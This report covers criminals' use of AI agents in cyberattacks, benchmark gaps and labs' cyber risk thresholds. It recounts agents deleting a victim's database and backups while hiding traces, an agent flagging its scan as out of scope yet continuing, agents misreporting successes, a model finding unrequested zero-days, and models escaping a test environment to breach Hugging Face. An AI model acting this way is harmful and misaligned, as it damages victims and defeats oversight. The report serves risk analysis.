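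DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, carried out complete attacks in Gambit's case. Benchmark results for the strongest models are little help in predicting what a cheap model can do when it is run a thousand times.

Current public tests would have covered the credential harvest reported by Google worse than any of the other cases. Some tests include stealing passwords from a compromised machine, but they don't measure how many passwords an agent can collect from other organisations in a few hours.

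### Mistakes and failed attempts

The agents also failed to break into more than 90% of the websites in NorForge's case and most of the espionage group's targets. Anthropic noted in its original disclosure that Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the spies had to check its work. Such false successes waste more of an attacker's time as the number of targets grows.

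Some mistakes made matters worse for the victims. Raymond (2026), in *AIでサイバー攻撃のコスト激減 数行の指示だけで27社に侵入、カード情報60万件超が流出*, describes an agent in the retailer campaign that deleted 180 of one company's database tables, backups included, while trying to remove its traces. The attacker had no obvious reason to want this, since a skimmer can't copy customers' cards while the shop is offline. Cheap, poorly supervised attacks can cause unintended damage, which an estimate based only on what attackers want to steal would leave out.

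The operators also made basic errors. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* reports that the beginner had asked the same Claude agent to edit his CV, which contained his name. Riley also mentions a suspected Chinese espionage group that tried to build an automated attack system with Google's Gemini but never finished it. Google shut down the accounts and other assets involved.

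Safeguards made agents hesitate more often than they stopped an attack. In the payment processor case, the scanning agent briefly flagged that the work might be outside its permitted scope, then continued. However, these logs come from attackers who got through, and someone who gave up after a few refusals would have left much less evidence.

### What case reports leave out

Case reports can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many attackers tried the same thing and failed, or how many of last year's breaches involved an agent. NorForge's campaign shows why this matters. The attacker broke into about 100 companies in 24 days. At that pace, one person would break into around 1,500 in a year, equal to nearly 7% of all the breaches in Verizon's latest report. The pace would be very unlikely to hold, because the easiest sites go first and publicity prompts defenders to respond.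 But nobody can yet tell whether there are a handful of such operators or hundreds.

The known cases are also biased towards careless attackers. Check Point, another security company, noted that every operation in its report for March and April 2026 was discovered through an attacker's mistake or an AI provider's monitoring, and none through the victim's own defences. An attacker who uses a downloadable model and secures their own server would probably not appear in any of these reports. Some attackers are already moving towards this approach. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese group that ran an open model inside its victims' cloud systems, where AI companies could not see it.

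This probably also affects the mix of methods. Attack logs on a server show website exploitation in great detail, but an agent that talks an accounts clerk into paying a false invoice may leave only an email thread, and the victim may never learn that AI wrote it. So the near absence of deception from the table is only weak evidence that criminals don't use agents for it.

Break-ins by AI agents are more likely to be publicized because they are new. A hundred of them make a Reuters exclusive, which is usually not true of a hundred break-ins with an ordinary script. Most of the investigators, including Gambit, NorForge, SOCRadar, CrowdStrike and Check Point, also sell security products or services and benefit if companies fear AI attackers. Anthropic and Google are describing misuse of AI that they or their competitors sell.

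The cases still deserve to be taken seriously, because Reuters checked the victims in NorForge's case and identified six in Aur0ra's, and Gambit confirmed some of the skimmers on live websites. The evidence for other claims is weaker. Gambit lists three kinds of evidence for its findings: stolen data and tools on the attacker's server, compromises it verified on real sites, and logs that include the AI's own reports of success. Agents sometimes report successes they haven't had, so any victim count based only on the logs could be too high.

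## Models that turn benchmark scores into expected harm

Reports of break-ins by AI agents include numbers of victims and some attackers' costs but no rates, so nobody can use them to calculate a yearly total. A benchmark score isn't enough either, because it mainly helps estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, which is only one part of the calculation. Researchers have tried to work out what else an estimate needs, and one group has built models that use benchmark scores to estimate expected losses in dollars.

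### Why ability alone doesn't measure risk

The argument that Lukošiūtė and Swanda made in 2025 has five steps:

1. To assess a risk, someone has to identify a hazard, estimate how often it will occur, and estimate the consequences when it does.
2. People who design a benchmark identify a hazard when they choose which ability to test.
3. The score is partial evidence about frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. But frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool, which the score doesn't measure.
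4. The score gives no information about consequences, which depend on who uses the ability and what they want to do with it.
5. So a score can't show by itself how large a risk is.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda assess adoption by asking whether a tool cuts attackers' costs, lets them attack many victims at once, needs little expertise and gets past existing defences. They assess consequences by asking how dangerous the likely users are, whether the tool makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it lets more people attack.

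The argument also applies to low scores, which don't prove that a risk is small. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda were mostly worried about exaggeration. Their main example is phishing. They thought researchers had probably exaggerated its risk, although critics of exploit-heavy tests say evaluators neglect this cheap attack.

AI-written phishing seemed to meet all the conditions for adoption, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing between 2022 and 2023. An industry count of phishing rose gradually until March 2023, then dropped suddenly when Freenom stopped giving away web addresses. If losing free addresses could cut phishing that much, the work of writing emails probably hadn't been limiting it.

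They also cite an argument by Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose. Only the most gullible people reply, so the scammers waste less time on people who will never pay. A test of how convincing an email is would then measure the wrong thing. The argument applies best to scams where a person has to handle the replies. If an AI agent can do that cheaply, scammers have less reason to put off sceptical readers.

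Lukošiūtė and Swanda described attackers' use of AI for phishing as low, but the users of banned Claude accounts later asked for help with phishing more often than with exploiting flaws. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's doubts about AI's effect on phishing have held up better, since phishing's share of breaches has barely changed.

### A test with the same gap

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also built a test with 100 prompts asking for the kind of small technical help an attacker might want from a chatbot. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with at least 90% of the prompts and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate, because the chatbots helped people who already had some knowledge work a little faster but didn't allow attacks on a much larger scale.

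None of the 100 prompts concerned initial access, the first step of a break-in. Lukošiūtė and Swanda explain that help with this step depends on the exact target, and that they chose tasks whose answers a program could check. So even though they set out to imitate real attackers, they left this step out for much the same practical reasons as other test designers. Their argument doesn't depend on the test, but this omission suggests that criticism alone won't fix the benchmarks.

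The moderate rating applied to chatbots that answered single questions. Lukošiūtė and Swanda said they would worry more if tools automated the work that follows a break-in, or if a downloadable model became much more accurate. Agents have since done much of that work in real attacks, including attacks by a beginner who broke into at least 14 companies. By the same criteria of cost, scale and expertise, agents now deserve a higher rating than chatbots did in early 2025.

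The main objection, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss themselves, is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so broad testing gives early warning even for abilities that look impractical. They accept that any list of risk factors will be incomplete, but reply that researchers with limited time still have to choose what to study.

They also give an example of choosing badly. Researchers have spent a decade on *adversarial examples*, small changes to an image that make an AI system misidentify it. The founding paper has more than 18,000 citations, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of an attacker using the mathematically optimised kind to harm a system in use. Their warning was fair in early 2025, but it fits AI hacking less well now that criminals have used agents against hundreds of organisations. It may still fit the hardest exploits, since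 only one publicly reported zero-day exploit appears to have been developed by a criminal group using AI.

### When a victim is worth attacking

Whether attackers adopt a tool depends largely on money, and economists of cybercrime studied this long before chatbots. Herley's 2010 paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates scalable attacks from targeted ones. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches. A criminal equipped to send five million phishing emails can send ten million at negligible extra cost, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* explains. A targeted attack requires work on each victim, so the attacker reaches far fewer people and has to find victims worth much more than average.

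In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Herley point out that a mass attack has to make a profit on average, not just work on some people. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, for example, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth. This helps explain why so many people with poor security come to no harm.

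For an attacker who pays for each attempt, the condition is roughly

chance of success × takings per success > cost per attempt.

In NorForge's case, a break-in had to bring in only about $60 to cover the cost of the attempts. If a skilled person had instead tested each site by hand for a hypothetical $2,000, with the same success rate of one in twelve, a break-in would have had to bring in $24,000. Many small online shops are worth more than $60 to a thief, but far fewer are worth $24,000.

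AI agents don't fit neatly into either of Herley's categories. Attacking twice as many websites costs about twice as much in model use, so the attack isn't strictly scalable. It is closer to a very cheap targeted attack. Rodriguez and colleagues were therefore right to ask how far AI lowers the cost of each stage of an attack. Attackers might even find the dogs' names worth collecting if an agent could find each one for a fraction of a cent.

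Low costs don't make every attack profitable. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* argues that attackers also need an efficient way to find suitable victims and a way to turn access into money. The profit condition predicts which attacks criminals will attempt, but not the victims' losses, which can be many times what the attacker earns.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

In December 2025, SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, published the most detailed attempt to combine these pieces. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to hacking. Swanda co-wrote the second paper, so it isn't wholly independent of the argument that ability alone doesn't measure risk. The models calculate expected yearly harm in the usual way,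 by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

SaferAI chose nine scenarios based on how common each kind of attack had been, whether it was realistic and whether AI was likely to help. The attackers range from amateurs to the best state hacking units, on a five-level scale from RAND researchers.

| Scenario | Attacker | Main method |
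|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | Amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing |
| Data theft and extortion | One to three people with about $10,000 | Bought credentials |
| Selling access to other criminals | One to three people with about $10,000 | Phishing and password-stealing malware |
| Knocking a service offline | Experienced criminal group | Flood of traffic |
| Ransomware, small company | About ten people with about $1 million | Flaw in a public-facing application |
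| Ransomware, large company | About ten people with about $1 million | Flaw in a public-facing application |
| Sabotage, smaller power company | Leading state hacking unit | Zero-day |
| Sabotage, large power company | Leading state hacking unit | Zero-day |
| Espionage against an arms maker | Top-priority state operation | Malware that keeps rewriting itself |

Three of SaferAI's nine scenarios start with phishing or bought credentials, which the standard public benchmarks leave out. But SaferAI didn't choose the scenarios to match the mix of real attacks, and they are too narrow for their losses to add up to the world's total.

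For each scenario, SaferAI first estimated the harm without useful help from AI. The small-company ransomware model starts with ten criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. To find the chance of success, it multiplies the chances of getting through the necessary steps of an attack, such as 60% for initial access and 65% for lateral movement. The product is 6.4%. Average damage is about $0.8 million per success, of which the expected ransom is only $165,000 and the rest is the cost of recovery. So

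10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The inputs are much less certain than this figure suggests. SaferAI got ten groups by starting with an estimated 700 ransomware partners of all sizes and repeatedly multiplying by the share that fitted the scenario. Its plausible range is one to 40 groups. The range for attempts is also wide, at 75 to 500 per group, because public records contain very little about failed attacks.

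The baseline may also be too low. At 200 attempts and a 6.4% success rate, each group succeeds about 13 times a year. SaferAI's reading of criminal cases and ransomware data suggests three or four successes per person a year, or about 35 for a group of ten. SaferAI gave more weight to how many attacks a group could realistically manage. That is defensible, but using the higher figure would nearly triple the expected harm before counting any effect of AI.

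### From a puzzle score to a dollar figure

To estimate what AI adds, SaferAI used two benchmarks as measures of ability: Cybench, the set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on real flaws for which software companies had paid researchers rewards. SaferAI then asked how each part of an attack would change if criminals had unrestricted access to a model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

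Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached answered these questions. Each gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. They did this for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each person.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimates of the total increase in harm were in some cases more than ten times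 the simulated experts' estimates.

The simulated experts were most conservative about the number of attackers and the number of attempts, which matters a great deal for cheap attacks. The results for the phishing and password scenarios may therefore be too low. They could also be wrong in some other way, since no human panel estimated them.

### What the models found

With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead or slow skilled attackers.

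The falls may be partly a statistical accident. SaferAI turned each estimate of a quantity into a distribution with the average

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lowest value is 0, the most likely is 1 and the highest is 10. The average is 2.3. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 1 but lowers the highest to 4, the average falls to 1.3. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and SaferAI names this as one cause of the two decreases. So the decreases are weak evidence that AI makes these attackers less dangerous.

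The models' largest increase in expected harm was in the amateur phishing scenario, but harm didn't rise or fall steadily with attackers' skill across the other eight. This is only weak evidence against the critics, because the nine scenarios also differ in target and method, so they can't isolate the effect of skill.

The results for the number of attacks are more favourable to the critics. The two largest increases were in phishing by amateurs and data theft with bought credentials. But attempts per attacker were not the largest source of change in any scenario. The simulated experts thought the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back.

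For small-company ransomware, the simulated experts' most likely values changed little:

| Factor | Without useful AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

SaferAI estimated a rise from 200 to 250 attempts a year for a team of ten. In 2026, NorForge's attacker, apparently one person, targeted more than 1,200 websites in 24 days. The comparison is loose, because SaferAI was counting attempts at a full ransomware attack and most of NorForge's were failed attempts to get into a website, but SaferAI's estimates still seem too low.

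Still, the human experts gave a good reason not to assume that more ability means more ransomware. New criminals need the trust of an established group, and better AI doesn't give them that. LockBit, once the largest group, had asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Someone who uses agents to steal card numbers may not need that kind of trust, so this obstacle could hold back some crimes much more than others.

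SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers to make decisions. With the best AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' 90% range for yearly harm from ransomware attacks on small companies ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion. The models also assume that defences stay constant and that attackers can get past any safeguards, which could both make the estimates too high. The formula treats its factors as independent, although higher profits would probably attract more criminals and heavy losses would make companies spend more on defence.

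### Many small attacks or a few large ones

An example shows how much the answer can depend on the quantities that benchmarks don't measure. All the numbers are invented.

| Attackers | Number | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled groups | 10 | 5 | 20% | $20 million | $200 million |
| Unskilled actors | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | $50,000 | $125 million |
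| Unskilled actors with cheap agents | 10,000 | 500 | 1% | $50,000 | $2.5 billion |

At first the skilled groups do more harm. Then cheap agents double the number of unskilled actors and multiply each one's attempts by ten. The unskilled actors' success rate stays at 1%, but their total harm rises to more than twelve times that of the skilled groups. If better exploits instead doubled the skilled groups' success rate, a hard exploit test might well detect the improvement, but expected harm would rise by only $200 million.

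One very bad attack can reverse the order again. If one of the skilled groups' ten successes costs $5 billion and the other nine cost $20 million each, their total for the year is $5.18 billion. Someone looking only at that year would conclude that skilled attackers were the main problem.

Over many years, the answer depends on how often such a disaster happens. The skilled groups' average would reach $2.5 billion only if one happened in about 46% of years, and would be about $700 million if one happened once a decade. Nobody has enough data to estimate the frequency of such rare events well. SaferAI lists them among its models' weaknesses because experts struggle to account for them when estimating an average.

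The $2.5 billion estimate is just as fragile because it assumes that five million attempts succeed at the same rate as 250,000 did. If attackers run out of easy victims, or defenders react, and the success rate falls to 0.1%, the total drops to $250 million. Less skilled attacks can also cause disasters. The Change Healthcare attack showed that a simple way in can occasionally lead to an enormous loss, and more attempts mean more chances for that to happen.

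### Phishing estimates based on exploit scores

The weakest part of SaferAI's models is the link between the benchmarks and attacks that need no exploit. SaferAI chose two benchmarks from about two dozen, looking for ones that were realistic, had fixed scoring and could be ranked by difficulty. Neither tests deception or the use of bought passwords, a gap SaferAI acknowledges. SaferAI's phishing estimates are therefore based on the assumption that a model's ability to solve puzzles or find flaws is some guide to how much it helps a fraudster.

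The problem also affects the ransomware models. SaferAI used Cybench to estimate how well AI would help criminals get a ransom, because Cybench's cryptography puzzles might indicate how well a model could encrypt a victim's files. But persuading a company to pay is a different skill, and SaferAI says in its paper that the benchmarks probably aren't closely related to ransom size.

The human experts disagreed about whether technical scores could predict success in extortion. Some pointed out that older models tended to improve at everything together, so a model that was good at coding was usually good at negotiating too. Developers now rely more on *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for getting results and works especially well on tasks whose answers a program can check. A model can therefore become much better at mathematics and code without becoming much better at writing to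 people. If these experts are right, exploit scores are becoming less useful for predicting how well a model can deceive people.

SaferAI assumes in its baseline that an AI system unable to solve even the easiest benchmark task gives attackers no significant help. That is plausible for exploits but doubtful for phishing, since a model can write a fluent, personal email without being able to solve a hacking puzzle. In a small 2024 trial, AI-written emails matched experts' emails at a time when models still failed most of Cybench. SaferAI's method could therefore count AI help with phishing as part of a world without useful AI.

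Cybench is now saturated, so high scores on it no longer help much in estimating harm. Any estimate that depends on it has reached its maximum, and a later model could make fraud much cheaper without changing that estimate.

Even for exploits, the conversion from score to ability is rough, because it reduces an uneven set of abilities to one number. The best system SaferAI had data for had solved five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113. It then credited the system with the 14 easiest tasks, because their ranks add up to 105 and including the 15th would have exceeded 113. The system had actually solved only two of those 14, and the three much harder tasks it solved counted only toward the total.

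Measuring phishing and leaked-password attacks separately would be better than extrapolating more carefully from exploit scores. Repeating phishing trials for each new model and testing leaked passwords at real companies would give success rates and costs that the formula could use directly.

The models at least make numerical predictions that can be proved wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and real losses don't change, researchers know they need to review the model. But that check requires loss records that separate the kinds of attack in each scenario, and the FBI's fraud figures don't.

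## Whether risk thresholds cover cheap attacks at scale

Developers usually decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards by comparing its capabilities with a written threshold, and rarely by estimating losses in dollars, as SaferAI's risk models do. Whether cheap attacks count therefore depends on the threshold's wording and on the tests the developer uses to check whether a model has crossed it.

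Two imaginary models help compare the thresholds' wordings. The *zero-day model* finds unknown flaws in well-defended software and writes working exploits for them. The *cheap-attack model* reuses published exploits, tries leaked passwords and writes convincing messages, all about as well as an ordinary criminal. It finds no new flaws, but it costs only a few dollars per victim and can attack thousands of people.

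### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI names two ways a model could do this. One is to automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and the other is to automate the work of finding and using "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

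A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal.

The zero-day model easily reaches High, and it reaches Critical if it works across enough systems. The cheap-attack model can't reach Critical, but there is a good case for rating it High. It closely fits OpenAI's explanation that High models could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by "significantly automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks".

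The two ways of reaching High that OpenAI names fit cheap attacks at scale less well. A small shop with unpatched software isn't a reasonably hardened target. A published flaw in the shop's website could count as operationally relevant, because OpenAI doesn't limit the term to new flaws, but a leaked password or a trusting employee isn't a software vulnerability. OpenAI introduces the two ways with the word "including", which suggests that the list is open. If the list were complete, mass exploitation of old flaws might reach High while password theft on the same scale wouldn't.

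*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 revision, also described the High level as vague. It criticized the emphasis on automation, arguing that AI could make human attackers far more effective before it automated their work.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and European rules, although it still treats the older one as the foundation. The new framework has three tiers for cyber offence. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat most of the wording of the older document's High and Critical levels. Tier 1, the lowest, includes models that give material technical help to live operations "using known attack methodologies", and one of its examples is a coordinated campaign against several organisations.

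Much of what the cheap-attack model does therefore appears in Tier 1, the lowest tier. The Tier 2 examples include scaling up the volume of existing attacks, but an "and" links this to technical novelty in finding and exploiting flaws. If a model has to show everything on that list, one that only makes old attacks cheaper stays in Tier 1. Tier 2 also refers to uplift for "small organizations", whereas the attacker NorForge watched was apparently one person. OpenAI could still place such a model in Tier 2, because these are examples and it makes the final decision on all the evidence.

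### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' cyber thresholds in a table in February 2026. The table doesn't include any changes the companies have made since then.

Anthropic's wording covers models that can significantly enhance or automate "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples are new chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware, and extensive, hard-to-detect network intrusions. The zero-day model fits this wording, but the cheap-attack model probably doesn't, because its attacks are simple and stealing card numbers isn't destructive in the usual sense.

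It is also unclear how much the wording required of Anthropic. The 2025 editions of its Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations among the abilities Anthropic was still investigating and set no fixed level of safeguards for them. Anthropic nevertheless restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which shows that a company can hold a model back without a formal threshold requiring it.

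Google DeepMind's threshold is the closest to a calculation of expected harm. A model reaches it by giving enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This wording can be read two ways. If severe scale means the total harm from all attacks, a model that helps with many cheap attacks could qualify. But if each attack has to be high-impact by itself, thousands of small thefts would not count.

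Meta describes outcomes instead of abilities, and lists three:

1. An automated attack takes over a company-sized network that follows best practice, for example by being fully patched and using multifactor authentication.
2. A model finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and fix them.
3. Fraud and scams cause widespread economic damage through "scaled long form" deception.

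The third outcome is the clearest recognition by any of these companies that many small losses can add up to a severe one, but it covers only deception. The agents in NorForge's case would fit none of the three outcomes, because their victims were too weakly defended for the first, the agents aren't known to have used zero-days, and they broke into websites instead of deceiving people.

Under the framework it published in February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of these outcomes and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. Unique enablement would be hard to show for scams, which criminals already run without AI. If a model gave significant help but wasn't essential, Meta wouldn't release it until it had reduced the risk.

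For two other members, whether a threshold covers cheap attacks depends on a few words. Amazon's threshold requires the discovery of "new, high-value vulnerabilities", which excludes the cheap-attack model. Microsoft covers some simple attacks at its Medium level, which includes models that help unskilled people with low-level phishing. Its Critical level includes meaningful help for a low-skilled person to "identify and exploit major vulnerabilities", and does not say that these must be new. Read literally, that would cover a model like the one that helped a beginner break into at least 14 companies.

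The Frontier Model Forum found that most of its members' thresholds concern either a non-expert who gains the ability to carry out sophisticated attacks or a model that carries out an entire attack by itself. Several also require the target to be well protected. That requirement makes sense for measuring a model's limits, but it excludes cheap attacks almost by definition, because those attackers choose victims who are poorly protected.

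### The European code and California's law

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments that companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by making it much easier for attackers to get started or by helping them scale up. OpenAI's governance framework uses almost the same description.

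The zero-day model clearly fits that description. The cheap-attack model fits the parts about scale and easier entry but not the word "sophisticated". The Code lets each company define its own measurable tiers, so whether OpenAI's tiers cover the cheap-attack model depends on how it applies Tier 2. If a company finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards or withhold the model.

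California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), as signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm. A model has to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. For hacking, the model also has to carry out a cyberattack, theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight.

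This definition doesn't mention skill, hardened targets or zero-days. If the zero-day model hands its exploits to a human who carries out the attack, it probably doesn't meet the oversight condition, however dangerous the exploits are. The cheap-attack model might meet that condition if an operator types a few instructions and leaves agents to work through a list of companies, but the $1 billion requirement would be harder for it to meet.

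SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with their own thresholds, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't ban a model that poses such a risk.

| Threshold | Difficulty or skill | Scale and automation | Severity | Zero-day model covered? | Cheap-attack model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Reasonably hardened targets or relevant flaws | Removes limits on scaling, mainly by automation | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes | Probably |
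| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-days or new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Many systems, or a whole attack, with little or no human help | Same as High | Yes, if it works on many systems | No |
| Anthropic | Sophisticated attacks | Enhances or automates | Destructive attacks | Yes | Probably not |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Severe scale; automation not required | High-impact attacks | Probably | Unclear |
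| Meta | Well-secured targets, except for fraud | Automated attacks, or fraud at scale | Widespread economic damage, for fraud | Yes | Only its scams |
| EU Code | Sophisticated attacks | Large scale; automation is one example | Large-scale harm | Yes | Unclear |
| SB 53 | Not specified | No meaningful human oversight | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | Only if it acts largely alone and does enough damage | Only if its thefts count as one incident |

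### Two thousand thefts of $1 million

If criminals used the cheap-attack model to steal $1 million from each of 2,000 companies, the total would be $2 billion, twice SB 53's $1 billion threshold. But if each theft is a separate incident, none would meet the threshold, because each is only a thousandth of it.

A court or regulator might instead treat a whole campaign as one incident, particularly if one person started it with one model and one list of targets. That reading becomes harder to defend as the campaign gets longer. NorForge's attacker broke into about 100 companies in 24 days, and at that pace would need about 16 months to reach 2,000.

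Even the generous reading does not cover the harm if the attackers are unconnected. If 200 criminals each rob ten companies, the total loss is still $2 billion, but each campaign accounts for only $10 million. Whether the harm counts at all then depends on how to treat cumulative uplift across many novices, which the Forum left open.

The single-incident rule excludes harm spread over many victims, but it doesn't exclude an attack just because the method is simple. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, for example, began with stolen credentials and cost the company's owner $3 billion, although lawyers could argue about how much of that was damage to or loss of property.

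OpenAI's governance framework repeats the $1 billion single-incident figure, but as one example of severe harm ("including risks that..."), so the framework could also count dispersed losses. The Preparedness Framework's definition doesn't require a single incident, but the damage has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. That means at least $200 billion, or 200,000 thefts of $1 million each, which is about twelve times the $16.6 billion in losses that victims of all internet crime reported to the FBI in 2024. The FBI's figure greatly understates total harm, but AI could still double ordinary cybercrime without coming near the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

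OpenAI also applies a test that makes it less likely to track gradual harm. Before it tracks a type of risk, it asks whether the harm would be immediate, or inevitable because nobody could take effective steps against it. A slow rise in thefts is neither, since banks can cancel cards and companies can install fixes. The test has limited effect here because OpenAI applies it when choosing which areas to track, and it already tracks cybersecurity. A model can reach the High level in that area by making existing attacks easier to scale, without anyone having to show that losses have reached hundreds of billions.

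### Scale in the wording, exploits in the tests

A risk threshold can miss a model that enables cheap attacks at scale because its wording doesn't cover the model or because the developer's tests don't collect the evidence needed to apply it. If the wording is the problem, even perfect measurements of the model won't trigger the threshold. Anthropic's threshold mainly has a gap in its wording, while the main problem with OpenAI's High level is the tests.

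Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was concerned about models working alone for longer, which could make brute-force attacks practical. These attacks try huge numbers of possibilities, such as passwords, so the concern was partly about volume. But the scores OpenAI cited as its models approached the High risk level were for capture-the-flag puzzles, on which GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

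OpenAI later dropped its own capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them. For the first model it rated Critical, it used a harder set, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes in detail:

- ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.
- An internal version uses flaws published after the end of Astra's training data. During this test Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find.
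- SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in large JavaScript engines, and ExploitGym has 869 known flaws to exploit.
- SRE-Bench has 262 compiled programs to take apart. Astra solved 99.2% of them within four attempts.
- Sandbox Bench tests whether a model can exploit software like that which OpenAI uses to contain its models. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets.

Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

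This is strong evidence that Astra resembles the zero-day model, and it is the right kind of evidence for the Critical level. But none of the automated tests measures how many weakly protected companies a model could rob on a $1,000 budget, or whether it could sort leaked passwords or deceive an employee. Irregular also tested Astra, and its private scenarios include some simulated employees, but OpenAI based its public case for Critical on exploits.

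This gap is more serious for weaker models because of how OpenAI uses test results. Before release, it runs automated tests with score levels set in advance. According to its governance framework, a low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. If the tests measure only exploits, the cheap-attack model gets a low score, and OpenAI could conclude that it falls below the High threshold, even though the threshold's wording describes it fairly well. OpenAI can also consider experts' opinions and monitoring data, which might prevent this mistake, but only if someone looked for the problem.

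The Forum's advice has a similar gap. It recommends testing whether a model can help much more than existing resources with planning attacks, finding zero-days, developing complex malware, gaining further access inside a network, and attacking hardened targets. Planning is useful for cheap attacks too, but the list includes neither the number of victims nor the cost per victim. The Forum does name phishing as something evaluations can test, and it recommends Mandiant's annual report for deciding which attacks to worry about. That report shows that intruders often get into cloud systems through phone calls.

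### What crossing a threshold changes

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires strong protection against misuse before a model at the High level is released, along with better security for the model itself. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

Astra was the first real test of the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level. The same summer, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, stricter isolation from the internet, and monitoring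 that used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Crossing the threshold therefore led to substantial changes, though it delayed the release by only weeks.

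OpenAI's description of what these safeguards must prevent also fits the zero-day model. They have to stop criminals from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. This requirement doesn't cover attacks on a small shop that hasn't installed its updates. In practice the protection is broader, because OpenAI also trains its models to refuse other harmful requests and applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky.

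The gap in the tests may therefore matter little for the strongest models. OpenAI has treated models as High since February 2026, and the refusals and monitoring that come with that rating can also catch requests for simple attacks. The gap matters more for cheap models that score poorly on exploits, because a developer could release them with lighter protection. It matters most for downloadable models, since nobody can monitor them after release.

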